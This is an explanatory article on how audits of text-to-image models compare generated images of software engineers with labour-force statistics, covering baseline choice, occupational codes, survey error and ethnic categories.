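# Judging generated images of software engineers against labour-force statistics: reference distributions and segregation indices

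## What an audit of generated workers compares

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Imagen, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of a software engineer" is neutral because it gives an occupation but not the engineer's gender, ethnicity or country. Researchers use neutral prompts to find out whom a model depicts when the user leaves these details out. An audit is a study that generates many images from set prompts and counts who appears in them.

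Audits of generated images of software engineers have mostly counted how many figures look male. In *How Do Generative Models Draw a Software Engineer?*, Fadahunsi, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2025) used three versions of Stable Diffusion to produce 6,720 images of people doing 56 software-related tasks, from fixing bugs to writing emails. Half the images came from prompts about "a person" doing the task and half from prompts about "a software engineer" doing it. In the second half, between 98% and 100% of the figures looked male, depending on the version.

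How far an audit's images are off depends on the standard they are compared with. Suppose that 2% of the images show women, and that women make up 19% of the workforce in question. The images then fall 17 percentage points short of the workforce share and 48 points short of an even split. Both figures are correct, but readers cannot interpret either one without knowing which standard it uses.

Researchers compared image search results with US labour statistics before they audited generated images. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google image results for 45 occupations with estimates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared labour statistics, image search results and generated images.

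### How a gender gets into the picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes the three-part design that most current models share. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A generator network then turns random noise into an image, guided by these numbers. In models such as Stable Diffusion, the generator works on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels. Because the noise differs from run to run, the same prompt can give different pictures, so auditors need many pictures per prompt. Fadahunsi and colleagues made 20 for each.

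A prompt can leave an engineer's gender unstated, but the resulting picture usually shows hair, a jawline and skin colour, from which viewers read a gender and an ethnicity. A figure seen from behind or in silhouette can avoid this, but such images seem to be uncommon in pictures of one person at work. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) looked at 134 single-person images from GPT Image 2, and their annotators labelled every figure as a man or a woman.

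The model fills in what the prompt leaves out with associations that its encoder and generator learned from huge collections of images and text, mostly from the internet. If "engineer" tended to appear with pictures of men in that data, the word makes the model more likely to generate a man. According to Smith and colleagues, the output often exaggerates the imbalance in the training images, because the generator tends to settle on the most probable kind of person for a given word. They cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which women made up about 25% of the training images for "engineer" and about 10% of the generated images.

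The person a model is most likely to generate varies between models. For prompts about the use of AI in software engineering, Entezami and colleagues got ten single-person images from GPT Image 2, all of men, and ten from Google's Imagen 4, all of women. For the bare prompt "person", Naik and Nushi found that 70% of DALL-E 2's figures looked male, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's looked female. The output can also reflect changes to the prompt, as well as the model's training. Smith and colleagues describe methods that detect a neutral occupation prompt and add a randomly chosen attribute, so that the model receives "female doctor" when the user typed "doctor".

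A user can do something similar openly. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) pairs the prompt "A software engineer coding at a laptop in an office" with a longer version that also requests diversity of gender and ethnicity across the batch. The short version specifies the laptop and the office but leaves the person's gender and ethnicity open. The long version instead measures how well the model follows an instruction about the mix.

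### The count, the reference distribution and the formula

An auditor of generated images has to choose how to count the people in them, what to compare the count with, and how to express the difference. Published audits differ on all three choices, and each can change the result considerably.

An audit counts the people in generated pictures and converts the counts into shares. A share is one group's part of the total, such as the 2% of figures who look like women, and a distribution is the full set of shares, which add up to 100%. The count relies on perceived gender or ethnicity, the label that an annotator or a classifier gives a figure from its appearance. The figure has no actual identity to check the label against. The auditor also has to decide which pictures and people to count. Across the prompt categories of Entezami and colleagues, women were 9 of the 134 people whom GPT Image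 2 drew alone (7%) and 212 of the 460 whom it drew in groups (46%). Pooling everyone gives 37%, which describes neither kind of picture and depends on how many people the model put in each group. Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since those about teams, meetings and management produced most of the groups.

The reference distribution is the set of group shares that the auditor compares with the shares in the images. Fadahunsi and colleagues used a parity baseline, which gives every group an equal share. They acknowledged that this may not match reality and argued that image models should counteract existing imbalances. A workforce baseline comes from official employment statistics for the occupation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, took theirs from the BLS, which reported that 22% of US computer programmers in 2023 were women. A training-data baseline,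 such as the 25% for "engineer" above, comes from the model's training images. Smith and colleagues found that auditors mostly adopt their target without defending it.

An auditor who uses a workforce baseline has further choices to make, starting with the country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women in Finnish statistics and cautioned that some would fall into a different group in other countries. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared images of 75 professions with both a US and a global baseline. Against both baselines, the images overstated the share of men more in stereotypically male professions than in stereotypically female ones, but this gap was about a third smaller with the global baseline.

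Matching the word in a prompt to an official job category can be hard. Gupta and Brown needed the percentage of women among cleaners, but the BLS has no single category for "cleaner". In a prompt, the word could mean janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution with it.

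Papers use "amplification" in different senses. Smith and colleagues use it to mean a shift away from the proportions in the training data, while Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap" is the distance from the US workforce. A model could amplify in one sense and not in the other, so the word is only useful with a stated reference distribution. Here it means that the images are more skewed than that distribution.

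Audits that use the same counts and the same reference can still report different scores because their formulas differ. Fadahunsi and colleagues take the absolute difference between the shares of male and female figures. For Stable Diffusion XL with "software engineer" in the prompt, this gives 0.96, which corresponds to 98% men and 2% women. Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score" is the distance of the male percentage from 50, which would be 48 for the same images. Both formulas measure departure from parity, but the first has a maximum of 1 and the second a maximum of 50. Reading 0.96 as "96% men" is close here only by coincidence, since the first formula gives 0.5 when 75% of the figures are men.

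Differences of scale are easy to convert, but a more serious problem arises when two formulas rank occupations differently, as happens with Gupta and Brown's results. Women appeared in 0% to 3% of their images of programmers, depending on the model, but made up 22% of the programming workforce. In the images of teachers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, women appeared in 17%, compared with 74% of the teaching workforce. The gap in percentage points is much larger for teachers, at 57 compared with 19 to 22 for programmers. As a ratio, however, the shortfall is greater for programmers, because women's share of the images is less than a seventh of their workforce share, compared with nearly a quarter for teachers. Programmers are also further from parity, at 47 to 50 points from an even split compared with 33 for teachers.

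In Naik and Nushi's data, the share of women in images of each occupation correlated strongly with the share in US labour statistics, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But only eight of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2, and seven for Stable Diffusion, came within five percentage points of the official figure. Correlation mainly measures whether the images show more women in occupations where women make up more of the workforce. A model that drew nearly all programmers as men and nearly all nurses as women could achieve a very high correlation while exaggerating every imbalance.

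### The table of occupations by group

The workforce figures in these comparisons come from a table of the number of people in each occupation and group, with one row per occupation and one column per group. Sociologists who study occupational segregation, the degree to which groups are distributed differently across occupations, start from the whole table, whereas an image audit usually uses one percentage calculated from one row.

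*The Persistence of Workplace Gender Segregation in the US* (Cohen, 2013) gives such counts for the 25 largest occupations among full-time, year-round US workers in 2010. The list does not include software engineers, but four of its rows are enough to show how the table works. The last two columns below are calculated as if these four occupations were the entire labour force, which keeps the sums short.

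| Occupation | Women | Men | Women as % of the occupation | % of all women who work in it | % of all men who work in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 2,391,057 | 111,126 | 95.6 | 66.8 | 2.5 |
| Managers, miscellaneous | 853,914 | 1,768,367 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 39.2 |
| Lawyers | 247,471 | 558,684 | 30.7 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| Driver/sales workers and truck drivers | 86,605 | 2,077,567 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 46.0 |

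Any row gives two shares of women that are easy to confuse. The row share is the percentage of people in the occupation who are women, and the column share is the percentage of all working women who are in the occupation. Lawyers and miscellaneous managers have similar row shares, at 30.7% and 32.6%. But there are about three and a half times as many women among the managers as among the lawyers, so the managers' column share is much larger.

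Charles and Grusky (1995), in *Models for Describing the Underlying Structure of Sex Segregation*, write Fⱼ and Mⱼ for the numbers of women and men in occupation j, and F and M for the numbers of women and men in the whole labour force. The share of women within the occupation is then Fⱼ / (Fⱼ + Mⱼ), and the share of all women who work in it is Fⱼ / F. The same counts can be made for ethnic groups, of which there are usually more than two.

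Segregation indices mostly use the column shares. The best known, the dissimilarity index, is half the sum of the absolute differences between women's and men's column shares across all occupations. Official statisticians publish both kinds of share. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Duncan Index of Dissimilarity* first defines women's share of employment in each major occupation group, then the index, which is calculated from each group's share of all employed women and of all employed men.

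Image audits use the row share, which is nearly the only option when an audit covers a single occupation. A hundred pictures of software engineers can show what proportion of the engineers look like women, but finding what proportion of all working women are software engineers would take pictures of every other occupation too, in realistic numbers. Auditors decide how many pictures to make of each occupation. Gupta and Brown made 100 images of each occupation with each Stable Diffusion model, so pilots and teachers carry the same weight in their data, whatever their numbers in the labour force.

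## How official statistics count women among software engineers

US labour statistics have no category called "software engineers". The closest is "software developers", which BLS put at 2.25 million people in 2025, 20.3% of them women. Women made up 18.5% of computer programmers and 50.6% of software testers, the occupations listed directly above and below in the same table. Figures also differ by survey, year and country, and an auditor needs to know where the differences come from before using any of them as a baseline.

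### From a job description to a code

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, ask what kind of work each person in a household does and what their usual duties are. One member often answers for everyone, so a parent or spouse may describe a software engineer's job. Coders at the Census Bureau then match the description to an entry in an occupational classification. Interviewers ask for each person's sex separately. The reference distribution is therefore based on reported sex, whereas an image audit classifies figures by how they look.

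The current US occupational classification, from 2018, has three codes that an auditor might choose for "software engineer". Code 15-1252 is for software developers, who work out what a program should do and design it. Code 15-1251 is for computer programmers, who write and test code, often to a developer's specification. Code 15-1253 is for software quality assurance analysts and testers. Many people do all of this in one job, so the code can depend on which duties the respondent mentions.

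People who give their title as "software engineer" are normally counted as software developers. An earlier edition of the classification called this work "computer software engineers". But the category also depends on duties, so an engineer who mainly writes tests could count as a tester, and one who now runs a department could count as a computer and information systems manager.

US official statistics class software developers under "computer and mathematical occupations", and civil and mechanical engineers under "architecture and engineering occupations". This makes it harder to match the word "engineer" in a prompt with an official title. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, hosts a file of US labour statistics from an image audit that pairs many official titles with short everyday names. It pairs "software developer" with software developers, 19.7% of whom are women.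 It pairs "engineer" with "Engineers, all other", a category for engineers not listed separately, with 16.3% women, and "IT specialist" with computer and information systems managers, with 26.7%. Each match is understandable, but a user who types "engineer" may well mean someone who writes software.

BLS also counts jobs by surveying employers, and the results suggest that the boundaries between the codes are loose. For May 2022, BLS reported 196,420 jobs for testers and 132,740 for programmers. The CPS figures for 2025 reverse the order, with 72,000 testers and 381,000 programmers. Neither the three-year gap nor the employer survey's exclusion of the self-employed seems enough to explain the reversal. Employers and households probably describe the same jobs differently. The employer figures aren't split by sex, so an auditor has to rely on the household surveys for the share of women.

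### Two American household surveys

The CPS samples about 60,000 eligible households a month. Its population is everyone aged 16 and over who is not in the armed forces or an institution such as a prison. The usual source for occupations is Table 11, which gives annual averages for several hundred detailed categories. It includes the self-employed and immigrants on temporary visas who live in the US, but not engineers in Bangalore or Warsaw who work for American companies.

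BLS prints no percentages for an occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers. There were about 29,000 computer and information research scientists in 2025, so their row has dashes instead of percentages. Testers, at 72,000, and web developers, at 66,000, are not far above the threshold.

Some publications use a narrower population from the same survey. *The Numbers Don't Add Up* (2026), a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), covers only employees who work at least 35 hours a week. Among them, 20.5% of software developers were women in 2025, almost the same as the 20.3% for all workers in the occupation. The restriction makes a larger difference across the whole workforce, where women were 44.9% of full-time employees in the IWPR figures but about 47% of everyone in work according to BLS. An auditor who compares software developers with occupations where part-time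 work is common should therefore take all the figures from one table.

The American Community Survey (ACS) is much larger. The Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million addresses a year and draws a separate sample of "group quarters", such as student halls and nursing homes. The Bureau handles small numbers differently from BLS, by printing a margin of error beside each estimate. That margin can be wide in a table for a single state, even for a whole group of occupations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupation by Sex for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026), a set of 2024 tables for Alaska, puts women at 24.6% of the state's production workers, plus or minus 6.7 points.

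Nationally, the ACS gives a lower share of women among developers than the CPS does. Data USA's *Software developers*, a profile on a website that repackages government data, lists 2,019,249 developers in 2024, 18.6% of them women. Data USA's *Computer programmers* lists 297,506 programmers, 19.3% of them women. The share of women is therefore higher among programmers than among developers in the ACS, the opposite of the pattern in the CPS.

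Auditors should be careful with the text on such websites. For example, Data USA gives 75.8% as the average annual growth in the number of software developers between 2018 and 2024, but that figure is the total growth over the six years.

### How much of the difference is sampling error

Both surveys reach only some of the country's software engineers, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different percentage of women. The margin of error describes how large these differences tend to be. BLS generally uses a 90% confidence level, which means that if it repeated the survey many times, the true value would fall within the margin of error of the estimate about 90% of the time.

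The ACS margins allow a fairly good estimate for developers. Data USA gives 375,243 women, plus or minus about 15,000, and 1,644,006 men, plus or minus about 31,300. If W and M are the numbers of women and men, w and m are their margins, and the two errors are independent, the margin for the share of women is approximately

√((M × w)² + (W × m)²) / (W + M)²

The ACS estimate of women's share is 18.6% for developers, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, and 19.3% for programmers, plus or minus 1.8 points. These estimates give no good reason to think that the two occupations differ in their share of women.

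The CPS is less precise, though the published table allows only a rough estimate of its margin of error. It samples about one household in 2,200, so 2.25 million developers correspond to about 1,000 people in the sample in any month, before allowing for households that do not respond. With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error around 20.3% would be about 2 points. It would be about 5 points for programmers, with about 170 people in the sample, and about 14 points for testers, with about 33.

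Averaging over a year narrows these margins, but by less than it would if the survey drew a fresh sample every month. A household stays in the CPS for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so the annual average counts many of the same people several times. A margin of one to two points seems reasonable for the annual developer figure. The 50.6% for testers is much less certain. It is good evidence that women make up a far larger share of testers than of developers, but weak evidence that most testers are women.

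The reported share of women among programmers varies from year to year, as one would expect from a small sample. Gupta and Brown took their 22% baseline from the BLS figures for 2023, and the 2025 figure is 18.5%. The share could really have fallen by 3.5 points in two years, but an auditor should not rely much on that difference.

Sampling error could also explain much of the gap between the surveys' figures for women among developers, 20.3% in the CPS and 18.6% in the ACS. Some of the rest may be real change, since the CPS figure is a year newer. The gap is much larger in a small category such as web developers, who were 36.8% women in the 2025 CPS and 28.8% in the 2024 ACS, according to Data USA.

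The 2025 CPS annual averages cover only 11 months because the federal government shutdown stopped data collection in October, and BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years. The effect on the share of women among developers is probably small. October would have contributed about a twelfth of the average, so it could have moved the annual share by half a percentage point only if October's share had differed from the average of the other months by about six points.

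### What happens when only the code changes

The table below collects the main US figures. The combined rows add up the women and the workers in the separate CPS categories.

| Who counts as a software engineer | Survey | Year | Women, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | CPS | 2025 | 20.3 |
| Software developers, full-time employees only | CPS | 2025 | 20.5 |
| Software developers | ACS | 2024 | 18.6 |
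| Software developers, applications and systems software (older category) | CPS | 2019 | 18.7 |
| Computer programmers | CPS | 2025 | 18.5 |
| Computer programmers | ACS | 2024 | 19.3 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | CPS | 2025 | 50.6 |
| Developers and programmers combined | CPS | 2025 | 20.0 |
| Developers, programmers and testers combined | CPS | 2025 | 20.9 |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | CPS | 2025 | 27.5 |
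| All computer and mathematical occupations | ACS | 2024 | 26.1 |

In the 2025 CPS, the share of women is 1.8 points lower among programmers than among developers, a difference within sampling error. The share among testers is 30 points higher than among developers, but hardly anyone would use testers alone as the baseline for "software engineer". Counting testers alongside developers and programmers is more realistic, and it raises the combined share by less than a point because the CPS has so few testers.

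That result depends on the CPS being right about the number of testers. If the three occupations had the sizes in the employer survey, with about 1.5 million developers, and the CPS shares of women were right for each, the combined share would be about 23%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the share of women among the people whom employers call testers and households call something else. It suggests that uncertainty about who is a tester changes the combined share by two or three percentage points, more than the choice between developers and programmers does.

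An auditor who used the whole group of computer and mathematical occupations would have a much larger sample and a more precise estimate, but the baseline would be seven percentage points higher than the CPS figure for developers. The group includes 569,000 computer systems analysts (44.0% women) and 677,000 support specialists (29.1% women), as well as statisticians and operations research analysts. Much of the estimate would therefore describe people whom few users would have in mind when they type "software engineer".

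### What happens when only the country changes

Most countries outside North America use or adapt the International Labour Organization (ILO) classification. It puts software developers, including people with the title "software engineer", in code 2512, applications programmers in 2514, and testers in a residual code, 2519. The UK's 2020 classification instead combines programmers and software developers in code 2134, which includes "software engineer" as a typical job title, and gives testing professionals a separate code. The fairest American comparison for the British code is therefore developers and programmers combined, of whom 20.0% are women.

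Britain's figures on women among software engineers come from the Labour Force Survey and the census. The survey is more recent, but so few people now respond that the Office for National Statistics suspended its headline estimates from the survey in October 2023. Estimates for one sex in one detailed occupation are even less reliable than the headline ones, because they rest on far fewer responses. The 2021 census of England and Wales reached nearly every household, so it has very little sampling error. However, it describes the workforce of March 2021, during the pandemic, and the next census is not due until 2031.

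Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes a figure for "ICT specialists" that often appears in discussions of women in technology. The figure comes from the member states' labour force surveys, and the category extends far beyond software to managers of computing services, support technicians, graphic designers, and people who install and repair electronic equipment. In 2023, women made up a little over 19% of ICT specialists in the EU, with national shares ranging from about 12% in Czechia to about 29% in Bulgaria.

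The EU average is close to the US figure for software developers, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two cover different sets of jobs. The spread between countries is more informative because Eurostat applies one definition everywhere, so most of the 17-percentage-point gap between Czechia and Bulgaria should reflect differences between the countries. Some of the gap will be sampling error, and some will come from the mix of jobs, since a country with many repair technicians and few analysts would have a lower share of women even if women's share of each job were the same as elsewhere. The Czech and Bulgarian figures can serve as the lowest and highest national values in a sensitivity test, but they do not measure the share of women among software engineers specifically.

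India is harder to include, although many of the world's software engineers work there. Its Periodic Labour Force Survey records occupations to three digits of a classification modelled on the ILO's, and at that level software developers share a code with systems analysts, web developers and testers. The ILO's own database has a similar limitation, because its comparisons between countries mostly use broad groups such as "ICT professionals". Women's share in India is widely quoted as more than a third, but that figure comes from Nasscom, the industry's trade association, and describes the staff of technology companies. Many of those staff work in personnel, finance or customer support, so the figure cannot serve as a baseline for software engineers.

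### Half a century of changing shares and changing codes

Women's share of American computing jobs rose between 1968 and 1992 but has since fallen. *Occupations by gender*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), puts women at 23% of workers aged 25 to 54 in computer and mathematical occupations in 1968, 35% in 1992 and 26% in 2024. A workforce baseline from the early 1990s would therefore have been about nine points higher than a current one, at least for this broad group.

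AIBM could make this comparison only because it used harmonised codes, which translate each period's categories into a single list but cannot do so perfectly. In 1968 the group was tiny and its jobs had little in common with those of 2024, so the 1968 figure deserves less weight than the later two.

Annual figures for programmers, a narrower occupation, go back to 2000. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has separate series for women and men employed full time. In 2000 there were 181,000 women and 508,000 men, so women made up 26% of the total. Their share was 24% in 2002 and 28% in 2004, and part of that movement is surely noise. But the fall from the mid-20s to 18.5% in 2025 is too large and too persistent to be noise alone. The 2025 figure includes part-time and self-employed programmers, so the comparison is slightly inexact.

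Programmers also made up a larger part of the field in 2000 than they do now. That year, about as many women worked full time as programmers as in the category that became software developers (179,000 in FRED). In the 2025 CPS, women developers outnumber women programmers by more than six to one. A baseline for programmers therefore describes a shrinking part of the field, whatever the share of women in it.

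The FRED series for developers ends in 2019, while the one for programmers continues to 2025, because the CPS adopted new occupation codes in January 2020 and replaced "software developers, applications and systems software" with the present categories. BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2019 lists women as 18.7% of the old category and has no row for testers. Women were 20.3% of developers in 2025, a rise of 1.6 percentage points. If the old category included some of the people who now count as testers, the 2019 figure should instead be compared with the 2025 figure for developers and testers together, which is 21.2%, a rise of 2.5 points.

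Web developers are a clearer case because the recoding changes the direction of the trend. Women were 41.4% of web developers in 2019 and 36.8% in 2025, an apparent fall of almost five points. Between those years, the new codes moved web and digital interface designers into a separate category, and 57.0% of these designers were women in 2025. With the two groups combined, the share of women in 2025 is about 47%, a rise of almost six points from 2019. Both changes are imprecise because the groups are small, but an auditor who compared the two tables by occupation name alone would have reported a decline.

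Counting developers and programmers together at least avoids problems caused by the shifting line between the two occupations. Women's share of the combined group was 19.0% in 2019 and 20.0% in 2025. Over the same period, their share fell from 20.3% to 18.5% among programmers and rose from 18.7% to 20.3% among developers. It is hard to know whether women moved from one kind of work to the other or people began to describe similar jobs differently.

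### Choosing a figure for an audit

For an audit that uses the US as its reference, 20.3% women is a sensible starting point. The published figures for developers and programmers range from 18.5% to 20.5%, and sampling error widens that range by a percentage point or two at either end. An auditor who counts testers as software engineers should allow for about 23%. The differences between these figures are small compared with their distance from 50%.

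The statistics are less helpful here because the prompt does not mention the US. Based on Eurostat's figures, an auditor could test the result against a range of about 12% to 29%, although those figures cover a wider set of jobs. If a model drew women in 15% of its pictures of software engineers, its share would be below every American figure in the table but above the Czech one. More precise surveys would not settle which comparison is right, because the auditor first has to decide which population of software engineers the pictures are supposed to represent.

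## Ethnic categories in statistics and in images

An auditor who uses American software developers as the reference group can take women's share from one column of a published table, and men make up the rest. The same table doesn't give usable ethnic shares, because the percentages for different groups overlap. Ethnic categories also vary by country, and they are mostly based on how people describe themselves, while image labels are based on how a figure looks.

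### Self-description and appearance

*Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau has relied on people's own answers about race since it began mailing out questionnaires in 1960. Before that, census takers usually judged race by eye. The federal rules on such data, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, later moved in the same direction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1977 version put people of mixed background in the category that best reflected how their community saw them. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method, but let observers classify people where that was more practical.

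Even a parent or spouse who answers a labour survey on an engineer's behalf knows where the engineer's family came from. A generated figure has no ancestry, so an annotator can judge its ethnicity only from skin, hair, facial features and perhaps clothing.

This difference could produce a gap even if a model copied the workforce perfectly. About 7.6% of American software developers are Hispanic. Suppose that annotators recognised only half of them as Hispanic from photographs. A perfect copy of the workforce would then score 3.8%, and the auditor would report that the model showed half as many Hispanic developers as it should. The one-half is only an illustration, but some undercounting seems unavoidable for a group defined by origin rather than looks.

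### Percentages that add up to more than 100

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes figures for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers, and notes that Hispanic people may be of any race. A Hispanic worker who is also White therefore appears in both columns. For the workforce as a whole, BLS's *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* lists 161.3 million workers in 2025, of whom 121.7 million were White (75.5%), 20.8 million Black (12.9%), 12.2 million Asian (7.6%) and 32.1 million Hispanic (19.9%). These percentages add up to almost 116. Without the Hispanic column they add up to 96, because BLS leaves out the smaller racial groups and people of more than one race.

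Dividing every figure by 1.16 would make the total 100, but it would also reduce the correct Hispanic share of 19.9% to about 17%.

According to Data USA's figures from the 2024 ACS, 51.6% of software developers were White, 33.6% were Asian and 7.5% were of two or more races, which leaves about 7% for Black developers and everyone else. The 7.6% who were Hispanic were counted through a separate question, and the profile does not show how they overlap with the racial categories. Non-Hispanic White developers therefore made up between about 44% of the total, if all Hispanic developers were White, and 51.6%, if none were. If half the people in an audit's images looked White, their share could be anywhere from six points above the workforce figure to nearly two points below it.

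The true value probably lies between these limits, because many Hispanic Americans do not identify with the categories offered in the race question. In the 2020 census, more than 43% of Hispanic Americans skipped the question or chose "some other race", according to an Associated Press report cited by Deseret News (2024).

The 7.5% figure for two or more races also needs careful interpretation. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that this group's share of the whole population rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to changes in how it asked the question and coded the answers. An auditor who compared software developers before and after 2020 could easily mistake the effect of those changes for a change in who writes software.

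### Building categories that do not overlap

To get shares that add up to 100%, an auditor needs each person's answers to the questions on both race and Hispanic origin. The Census Bureau releases anonymised individual records from the ACS, known as microdata. Each record includes a person's occupation, race and Hispanic origin, and a weight, which is the number of people the record represents. The auditor selects the software developers, puts everyone of Hispanic origin in one group, and sorts the others by race, with a separate group for people who report more than one race. Each group's share is the sum of its weights divided by the sum for all developers. A single year's file covers roughly 1% of the population, so it should contain about 20,000 developers, enough for all but the smallest groups.

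This procedure puts a Black developer from a Dominican family in the Hispanic group. An annotator would probably label a similar-looking person in an image Black. Sorting by race first would avoid that mismatch, but it would leave no Hispanic group.

Microdata also show how ethnicity and sex combine. Women made up 14.4% of White developers in 2024, according to Data USA, compared with 18.6% of all developers. That implies women were about 23% of developers who were not White. Multiplying the White share of developers (51.6%) by the female share (18.6%) gives 9.6%, but White women were actually 7.4% of developers.

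The Census Bureau does some of this sorting in its Equal Employment Opportunity tabulation, which employers use to compare their staff with the available workforce. The tabulation counts Hispanic workers once, whatever their race. But the edition based on survey answers from 2014 to 2018 is old for this purpose, since the number of software developers grew by about three-quarters between 2018 and 2024.

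A similarly named source, the reports that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), is less useful because it has only ten broad job categories and groups software developers with accountants and lawyers as "professionals". *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) explains that companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers since 1966. If an employee declines to state an ethnicity, the employer may record one by observation, so a few of these entries are based on appearance, as image labels are. The reports cover about 50 million employees. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending them. The proposal still needed final approval in mid-November, according to Grossi.

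### The 2024 US standard and its status in 2026

*The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), which sets the federal rules, replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with a single question that allows several answers. It also made "Middle Eastern or North African" a category separate from White, bringing the minimum list to seven: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African.

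Under this standard, a Colombian engineer can tick "Hispanic or Latino" alone. That should reduce the overlap between categories, but people who tick two boxes will still be counted twice unless statisticians put them in a separate group.

So far, few of the statistics that an auditor would use have the new categories. The standard took effect in March 2024, but agencies have until 2029 to comply. The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as March of that year, while DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* gives it as September. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, just to submit their plans. The Census Bureau has dropped its plan to put the new question in the 2027 ACS, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.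 ACS figures on software developers will therefore use the old categories at least through the 2027 survey.

The Census Bureau went further in September 2026 and proposed not asking about race or ethnicity in the 2030 census. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes, had counted 149,928 public comments when the consultation closed in November. By April 1, 2027, the Bureau must tell Congress which topics the census will cover.

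This would not remove the workforce baseline, because the ten-year census doesn't ask about jobs, and Contreras reports that the ACS could still ask about race. But most surveys depend on the census to make their samples representative. If a sample has too few people from a group, statisticians give those people more weight, and they need a reliable count of the group to know how much. The ethnic shares for software developers would therefore probably become less certain during the 2030s, even if the survey questions stayed the same.

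### The same engineers in the US and in England and Wales

The 2021 census of England and Wales asked one question about ethnic group, with 19 options under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. Each person gave one answer, so the shares add up to 100% without processing microdata.

"Asian" covers much the same people in British and American statistics, including those of Indian and Chinese origin. Annotators may still apply the word differently, since in everyday use it tends to mean South Asian in Britain and East Asian in the US. "Arab" has its own box under Other in England and Wales, but none in current American surveys. "Hispanic" is a category only in the US.

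The table below gives the usual category for developers from five family backgrounds. Any of them could answer differently, since the choice is theirs.

| Family origin | US surveys in 2026 | US standard of 2024 | England and Wales, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Asian | Asian | Asian (Indian) |
| China | Asian | Asian | Asian (Chinese) |
| Egypt | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Other (Arab) |
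| Iran | White | Middle Eastern or North African | No box; a written answer |
| Colombia | Hispanic, plus a race | Hispanic or Latino | No box; a written answer |

The Egyptian row makes the largest difference to the count of White developers. When a form has no Middle Eastern or North African box, people from those backgrounds tend to select White, according to the Census Bureau (2024). Suppose 520 of 1,000 developers are White by current American rules, and 40 of those 520 have Egyptian or Lebanese families. The White share is 52% under those rules, but it would be 48% under the 2024 standard or in England and Wales, where those 40 people would count as Arab. An auditor who compared images with an American baseline and then a British one could report a four-point difference between two identical workforces.

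### Racial labels from a classifier

Many auditors give each figure a racial or ethnic label, as Fadahunsi and colleagues did with five categories. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used DeepFace, a free software library that assigns each face to one of six groups. The study covered 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, made from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" that mention no occupation. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the faces White, 1.5% Latino or Hispanic, 1.2% Black and 0.2% Asian.

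A face classifier such as DeepFace measures how closely a face resembles the faces that carried each label in its training data. Some of these labels differ in meaning from the survey categories they resemble. DeepFace has separate groups for "Asian" and "Indian", so an auditor would have to combine the two before comparing them with the 33.6% of developers who are Asian in the ACS. It also assigns "Latino Hispanic" by appearance, whereas American surveys treat it as an origin that people of any race can have.

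No official statistic counts software engineers by the ethnic label a classifier or a stranger would give them. An auditor could produce such counts by running the classifier used on the generated images on photographs of real engineers, so that both sets of images are labelled the same way. The photographs would have to come from a representative sample of engineers, which staff pages on company websites do not provide.

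### Skin-tone scales

Skin tone is something that a picture does show. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, has six types. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and covers dark skin better. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, assigned Fitzpatrick types by computer from the individual typology angle, a measure of skin colour:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

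Here L is the skin's lightness, from 0 to 100, and b is how yellow it is. Lighter skin gives a larger angle. A face with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, which dermatologists usually call "light". If dimmer lighting in the picture lowers L to 60, the angle falls to about 34 degrees and the same face is classed as "intermediate".

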